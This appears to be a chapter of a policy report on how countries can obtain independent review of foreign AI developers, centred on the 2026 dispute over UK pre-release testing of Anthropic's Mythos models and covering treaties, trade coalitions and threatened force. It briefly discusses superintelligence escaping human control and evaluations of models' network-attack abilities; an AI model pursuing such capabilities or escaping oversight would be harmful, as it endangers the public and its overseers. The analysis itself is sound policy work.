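Meta's history is the best evidence of what disapproval alone achieves, and it is discouraging. European criticism did not persuade the company to sign the EU's AI code of practice in July 2025, when every other large American developer signed at least part of it. Meta moved towards federal testing only when the US government, which has the power to delay its products, asked it to.

The next test of whether pressure works on OpenAI is its follow-up with Transluce in early 2027. The accord requires independent assessment but not the access an employee has, so it couldn't explain a decision by OpenAI to open its internal messages and let assessors choose whom to interview. If OpenAI did that, critics who kept quoting Altman's own words could fairly claim some of the credit, unless another incident or a new law came first.

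## What can other countries do when a government keeps its AI developers closed to them?

A foreign evaluator needs the developer's consent to test an American AI model, and may also need the American government's. British officials learned this in September 2026. Their AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, had been testing American models before release under voluntary agreements. It is the best-funded government body of its kind, according to Business Standard, but it has no legal power to make a company hand over a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

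### A model that stayed in the United States

On 12 June 2026 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order, quoted in RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic suspended both models for every customer because complying case by case would have been difficult.

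The Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Allies had already objected. Australian experts and citizens published an *Open Letter Opposing the Suspension of Australian and US Allies Access* (2026) the day after the order. Yoo (2026) reports in *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* that delegates from national AI safety institutes, meeting in Seoul, asked the American government for earlier information.

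On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to a group of vetted American organisations, and not to the British institute. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* describes this as the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. The institute had a particular interest in the model because it had found in April that an earlier Mythos was the first to complete its 32-step simulated attack on a computer network, in three out of ten attempts.

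Anthropic said only that it was working with the American government to widen access. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, which summarises the *Financial Times*, says that some British officials suspected the American government of asking Anthropic to hold the model back, but could not confirm it. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that the Cabinet Office reminded reporters that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release only days earlier. That test is evidence against a general closure.

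On 24 September, *Politico* reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute until American agencies had tested them. A senior American official told *Politico* that this was the policy for every new frontier model because the developers were American companies. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director and notes that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Two days before the report, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

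The White House had asked for American agencies to review models first, which is milder than barring foreign testers. But if those agencies finish the day before a launch, foreign testers get the model no earlier than customers do.

British ministers did not publicly criticise Anthropic or the White House. The government said that it was working closely with both and that no country could manage these risks alone. In a letter published that month, the institute wrote that Anthropic had not given Mythos 5.1 to anyone outside the United States, so the company had not singled Britain out.

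On 11 October, *The Telegraph* reported that the White House had reversed the request. The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced in a speech that the institute was testing the latest models, "including Gemini 4 Argon". The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes him saying that Britain had worked with the American government and the developers to "retain" its access.

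The announcement confirmed less than the headlines suggested. Gemini is Google's model, but the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, and Narayan named no Anthropic model. The Indian Express notes that he did not name all the models under test and that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. Outsiders could not check, because Narayan had told Parliament in January that the government's policy was to give no "running commentary" on the models it tests (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). By early December the institute had published results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The institute could hardly have tested that version without OpenAI's help, though OpenAI may have supplied it after the release.

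### Why the White House changed course

*The Telegraph* credited Narayan's lobbying, but Narayan gave some of the credit to King Charles, who had gathered AI executives at Dumfries House in Scotland, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. That meeting took place on 17 September, a week before the request became public. *We will not lose control of our destiny* (Stan, 2026) reported that it produced no commitments. It may have given ministers useful contacts, but the executives there could not withdraw a White House request.

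The request may also have ended because American agencies had finished testing the September models, leaving officials no further reason to hold them back. This fits the official's description of a queue, but *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) describes a broader change, under which American developers can share models with Britain before release without displeasing the administration.

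The White House was becoming less hostile to oversight in general at the time. On 9 October President Trump's new AI task force told developers they must report security incidents. American officials also had a practical reason to let the British institute run tests, because it has more capacity than its American counterpart, according to the auditing researcher Miles Brundage.

No account mentions a British threat or comes from an American official who explained the decision. The case therefore fits Terman and Voeten's finding that friendly governments get more of what they ask for, but it does not prove that Britain's request made the difference. Secrecy probably helped, because American officials had defended their government's request only anonymously and could drop it without a public retreat. They also lost little by dropping it, since American agencies could still test every model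 themselves.

When asked about the arrangement's future, Narayan said that a country relying on another's technology has to be "clear-eyed" about whether that will last. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to depend less on early access. They suggest that it help British auditing firms meet a common standard and build on Inspect, its free testing software, which several other governments' institutes already use. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute calls any British strategy that relies on the government's institute for more than two years "unserious". He argues that American officials increasingly see their lead in AI as a security asset, and could come to see a British-led network of testers as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

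### What the American and Chinese governments will accept

The American government accepts outside review of its developers by its own officials or by auditors the companies hire. It treats testing by allies as a favour it can withdraw, and it opposes any international body with authority over American companies. In September a White House official said the United States would press the other G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies (Stan, 2026, *US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*). When the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a single set of global principles at the United Nations that month, Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme".

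China's government is friendlier to international bodies, at least to new ones that it helps to design. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, and China offered Shanghai as the headquarters. But Chinese officials describe the organisation's work mainly as sharing technology and coordinating rules, which it could do without access to unreleased models. They have not offered foreign evaluators such access to Chinese models. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the US and Chinese governments as moving further apart. Kim Myuhng-joo, who heads South Korea's AI safety institute, worries that tighter controls by both could leave other countries at a strategic disadvantage.

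The United States and China agreed on something narrower after Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026. The American side announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the Chinese government called an AI dialogue. Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November.

An incident channel can come before external review, but it is not itself a review, because each government decides what to tell the other. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other at once about any accident that might lead to a nuclear explosion. Their inspectors began visiting each other's missile sites under a treaty 17 years later, in 1988. If an AI channel opened in 2026 took as long to lead to inspections, they would start in 2043.

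### Autonomous weapons and the consensus rule

Other governments have tried for more than a decade to build a norm on AI in warfare that the strongest military powers do not want. Since 2014, governments have discussed autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision on each attack, in Geneva. The talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary bombs. In 2023 the treaty's members told a group of experts to draft elements of an agreement and report to the review conference in November 2026.

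The group and the conference both work by consensus, so any text needs the agreement of the governments most opposed to new rules. Russia, India, Israel and the United States have argued that the existing laws of war are enough. China supports a ban, but defines the banned weapons so narrowly that few real systems would qualify. One condition is that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started.

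Supporters of a treaty took the question to the UN General Assembly, where no government has a veto. In November 2025 its disarmament committee voted 156 to 5 to urge the experts to finish their work with a view to negotiations. The United States and Russia voted against the resolution, though the United States had supported a similar one the year before. At a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed the final declaration. The United States and China declined.

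Support in the General Assembly is far above one third of states, the point at which Finnemore and Sikkink expect a norm to spread by itself. But a vote there doesn't change what governments do, and a ban can't achieve its purpose without some of the states that oppose it. Campaigners therefore talk of copying the land mine ban, which governments negotiated without requiring consensus and without the United States, Russia or China.

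Inspections would be hard to include even in a successful treaty. An inspector can count land mines, but two drones that look identical may run different software, which an operator can change in minutes. Governments may have to settle for rules on conduct and for evidence that emerges after an attack.

### A compact or an agency

In his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan used history to argue for creating institutions as well as rules. Britain's first laws to protect children in factories achieved little because nobody enforced them. In 1833 the government created an inspectorate, with four inspectors for thousands of mills.

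In June 2023 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said he favoured an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, because that body combines expertise with limited regulatory powers. He added that only member states could create it. The previous month, Sam Altman and two other leaders of OpenAI had written that the most powerful AI projects would eventually need an international authority that could inspect systems and require audits.

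The nuclear precedent is awkward because the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers accept inspections only voluntarily, at sites they choose to offer. An AI agency created on the same terms could require inspections in other countries, but not in the two with the most advanced developers. If it reported a violation to the Security Council, either of those two could veto a response. Supporters can answer that the atomic agency opened in 1957, thirteen years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, so it already had trained staff and working methods when governments wanted them. An AI agency without powers could likewise prepare in case a disaster changes governments' minds.

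On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that he wanted something looser, a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety that governments would agree when Britain hosts the G20 summit in November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists four safeguards: humans keep control of AI systems, developers disclose risks and incidents, independent experts assess how well companies manage the risks, and the public benefits. Only the third is an external review, and Burnham has offered the institute's staff to help with it.

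enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which retells a *Politico* report, quotes a senior figure who wants to build "almost" a coalition of the willing. It expects Burnham to avoid any substantial step when he takes over the G20 presidency from Trump in Miami in December, and to begin private talks instead. He needs both the American and the Chinese governments to agree, so he has reason to start with the least demanding version.

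Companies readily support principles that require little of them, as the king's initiative shows. On 4 December executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon attended the launch of the Dumfries House Principles at Buckingham Palace. According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), the principles hold developers and those who deploy their systems jointly responsible for foreseeable harms, but they were not designed to shape regulation. Other countries could still cite them later as the companies' own words.

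### Selling only what has been tested

A country without leading AI developers can still set rules for companies that sell to its customers. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and artists' rights, argued in response to the Mythos dispute that an institute that relies on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. The European Union already does part of this through its AI Act.

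*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues, proposes a new organisation that would certify countries instead of companies. Its assessors would check whether a government supervised its AI developers properly, much as American aviation officials assess foreign regulators. Member countries would refuse imports whose supply chains used AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting specialised chips to those countries. The organisation would not need to see every company's secrets, because each government would inspect its own developers.

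This approach suits the British problem because it puts the burden on the government that refuses access. The best precedent is the dispute over American inspections of Chinese audit firms. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that would ban trading in a company's shares if inspectors could not examine its auditor for three years in a row. The Chinese authorities signed an agreement on inspections in August 2022. More than thirty American inspectors then worked in Hong Kong for nine weeks, and in December their agency announced that it had complete access for the first time. The access was real, since the agency's reports the following May found serious faults in seven of the eight audits it had reviewed at two large firms.

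Two weeks before the agreement, five large Chinese state-owned companies, including the oil company PetroChina, announced they would leave the New York exchange. The Chinese government opened most of the files, and some of the most sensitive companies left. AI developers could similarly sell their tested models abroad and keep the most capable ones at home.

Mythos 5.1 shows the difficulty of threatening a sales ban. Anthropic was not selling it in Britain, so Britain had no sale to forbid. The June order also showed that the American government will sometimes cut off foreign customers itself, and a threat to refuse a product puts little pressure on a government that is already withholding it. A country that refused a model would also harm itself by denying its cybersecurity defenders a useful tool. The EU's cybersecurity agency negotiated for months to test the older Mythos 5.

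### Raising the price in steps

In *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Alex Amadori and colleagues propose a coalition that starts without the United States or China. Members would ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at nearly every mental task, within their own borders. They would also submit to verification and restrict AI-related trade with non-members. Penalties would rise towards broad economic sanctions as an outsider came closer to building superintelligence, and members could eventually treat a persistent attempt as grounds for self-defence. Amadori and colleagues argue that middle powers would lose no matter who won the race, and that each new member would give outsiders more reason to join. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, works partly in this way, since its members may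 not trade the controlled chemicals with non-members.

Suppose a holdout's AI companies earn 100 units abroad and admitting foreign reviewers would cost the holdout 12 units. The coalition first bans a tenth of the holdout's AI sales to coalition members, then three-tenths, and finally all of them.

| Holdout's sales to coalition members | Loss at step one | Loss at step two | Loss at step three |
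|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 100 | 3 | 9 | 30 |
| 60 of 100 | 6 | 18 | 60 |

The smaller coalition has to ban the holdout's products completely before the holdout gives way. The larger one succeeds at the second step, which spares its members most of the harm of losing those products. Recruiting members can therefore do more than imposing harsher penalties.

Suppose instead that the holdout is racing for a decisive advantage, and its leaders believe that opening up would forfeit a 5 per cent chance of a lead worth 2,000. Their expected loss from opening would be 100, more than even the larger coalition can take from them. The coalition would have to change what the leaders believe about that lead.

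Early members would also have to withstand retaliation. China restricted Australian exports after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19, and the United States could withhold models, chips or military help. Several middle powers supply technology that both China and the United States need. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. But the Netherlands and Taiwan depend heavily on American goodwill, so they would be risking their security for a rule about AI.

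### A treaty with force as the last resort

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, has proposed a treaty centred on the two leading powers. Aaron Scher and three colleagues there published the draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in November 2025. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and require monitoring of those above 10²². Outside estimates put the training of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, twenty times the limit. Owners of more than sixteen top-end chips or their equivalent would have to keep them in declared, monitored places. The treaty would also forbid research that leads towards superintelligence.

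The agreement Scher and colleagues propose relies on checking chips because they expect the parties not to trust one another. They admit that the political will for it does not yet exist, and that better training methods could make its limits ineffective.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the founder and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. If a country refuses to stop building it, they want other powers to start by explaining that they fear for their own lives. If diplomacy fails, those powers should be ready to sabotage the project and then to destroy the data centre, even if its owner has nuclear weapons. In an earlier essay for *Time*, Yudkowsky wrote that governments should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent a large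 training run.

Their conclusion follows if they are right that superintelligence would leave no survivors, since a nuclear war might leave some. They also argue that force would rarely be necessary, because a government that understood the danger would not want to build superintelligence, and a clear warning would deter one that didn't. Many AI researchers think extinction is much less likely, and the same comparison can lead them to the opposite conclusion.

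In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang defend threatening force without a treaty. They expect rival states to deter one another from racing for dominance in AI because each could sabotage the others' projects, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, with strikes on data centres. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation replied that states could neither monitor such projects reliably nor be sure of stopping them, so the threats could start a war without stopping the projects.

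The legal and practical objections to attacking a country that refuses outside review are stronger than the general horror of war. The UN Charter allows force in self-defence against an armed attack or when the Security Council authorises it, and few lawyers would call a training run an armed attack. The countries most likely to refuse are the United States and China, which have nuclear weapons and can veto any authorisation. A strike might also lead the target to hide its next project, and bombing can quickly end inspections, as it did in Iran.

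Attackers would also strike innocent sites by mistake. Suppose one in a hundred suspicious sites holds a forbidden project, and intelligence officers classify 95 per cent of both forbidden and innocent sites correctly. Out of 10,000 sites, they would flag 95 of the 100 real projects and 495 of the 9,900 innocent sites. If attackers struck every flagged site, only about one strike in six would hit a real project. Inspectors could sort the sites without killing anyone, so the case for force is weakest where a government might still let inspectors in. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that they propose force only after a government has refused inspection, and that a large data centre uses enough electricity to be much easier to identify than a hidden laboratory.

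### Could disapproval reach a determined holdout?

A government that has taken control of its leading AI project and thinks its lead will decide the next century might refuse every foreign reviewer. Few of the holdouts that gave way to pressure were this determined, and those that were, such as Israel in the 1960s, gave visitors a managed tour.

Allies are the most promising source of pressure, since Britain apparently got its access back within 17 days of the report and without a public quarrel. But the White House had only asked developers to make the British wait. It might respond very differently to a request to see a secret military system. China has fewer allies whose approval it needs. Allies could get further with smaller requests, such as asking that British and American officials test a model together. The two countries' institutes did this with models from Anthropic and OpenAI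 in late 2024.

The people who build the systems have more power over their employers than diplomats do. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and the board reinstated him within days. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and the company let it lapse. Google also promised not to build AI for weapons, then dropped the promise in 2025. Both protests were against company decisions, whereas a government can classify a project so that staff who talk about it risk prison. But a government cannot easily replace people who resign, especially if it excludes foreign nationals, who include some of the best candidates.

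Critics can also quote a government's own statements against its refusal to allow outside review, a tactic called rhetorical entrapment. American officials have demanded entry to laboratories in Wuhan and enrichment plants in Iran, and in September Trump signed an accord that includes outside auditors. Chinese officials tell the United Nations that AI must stay under human control. But neither government has promised to admit foreign testers, so Trump can reply that an auditor need not be a foreigner, and China can reply that its own regulators keep control. The tactic would work better on a government that had signed even a vague compact, which is an argument for Burnham's modest text.

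There is little time for any of this to work, because AI is advancing quickly. In the institute's tests, Mythos managed the easier simulated attack in only some of its attempts. Eight months later, two models had solved the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. The Manchester summit is almost a year after that, and the campaign for women's suffrage took more than eighty years to persuade a third of states. Norms can spread much faster after a disaster, as they did among clothing brands in the three weeks after Rana Plaza. That helps only if the disaster is small enough to learn from and somebody has already drafted the rules and trained the inspectors.

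Other countries find it harder to respond to secrecy than to delay. Monitoring stations can detect a nuclear test from another continent, which is one reason the halt in testing has held without inspectors. Outsiders have no similar way to detect a company training a model or using it to design the next one. Satellites can find large data centres and investigators can follow shipments of chips, so a government would struggle to hide the scale of its effort. Neither method shows what the computers are doing. Foreign critics could therefore shame a government that refuses review for building an enormous data centre, but they would need inspectors or a defector to show that it had broken a rule about dangerous AI.

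The greatest obstacle to outside pressure is what a government expects to gain by refusing review, which depends on what its leaders believe. A government that expects a decisive lead will put up with almost any criticism. If its leaders came to think that they could not control the system either, they would expect to gain less, or even to lose, and would start to see inspections of every country, including their own, as protection. Evidence about the risk might therefore influence them more than condemnation. Much of that evidence would have to come from tests the leaders trusted, and their own scientists are better placed to provide it than foreign evaluators whom the government has refused to admit.
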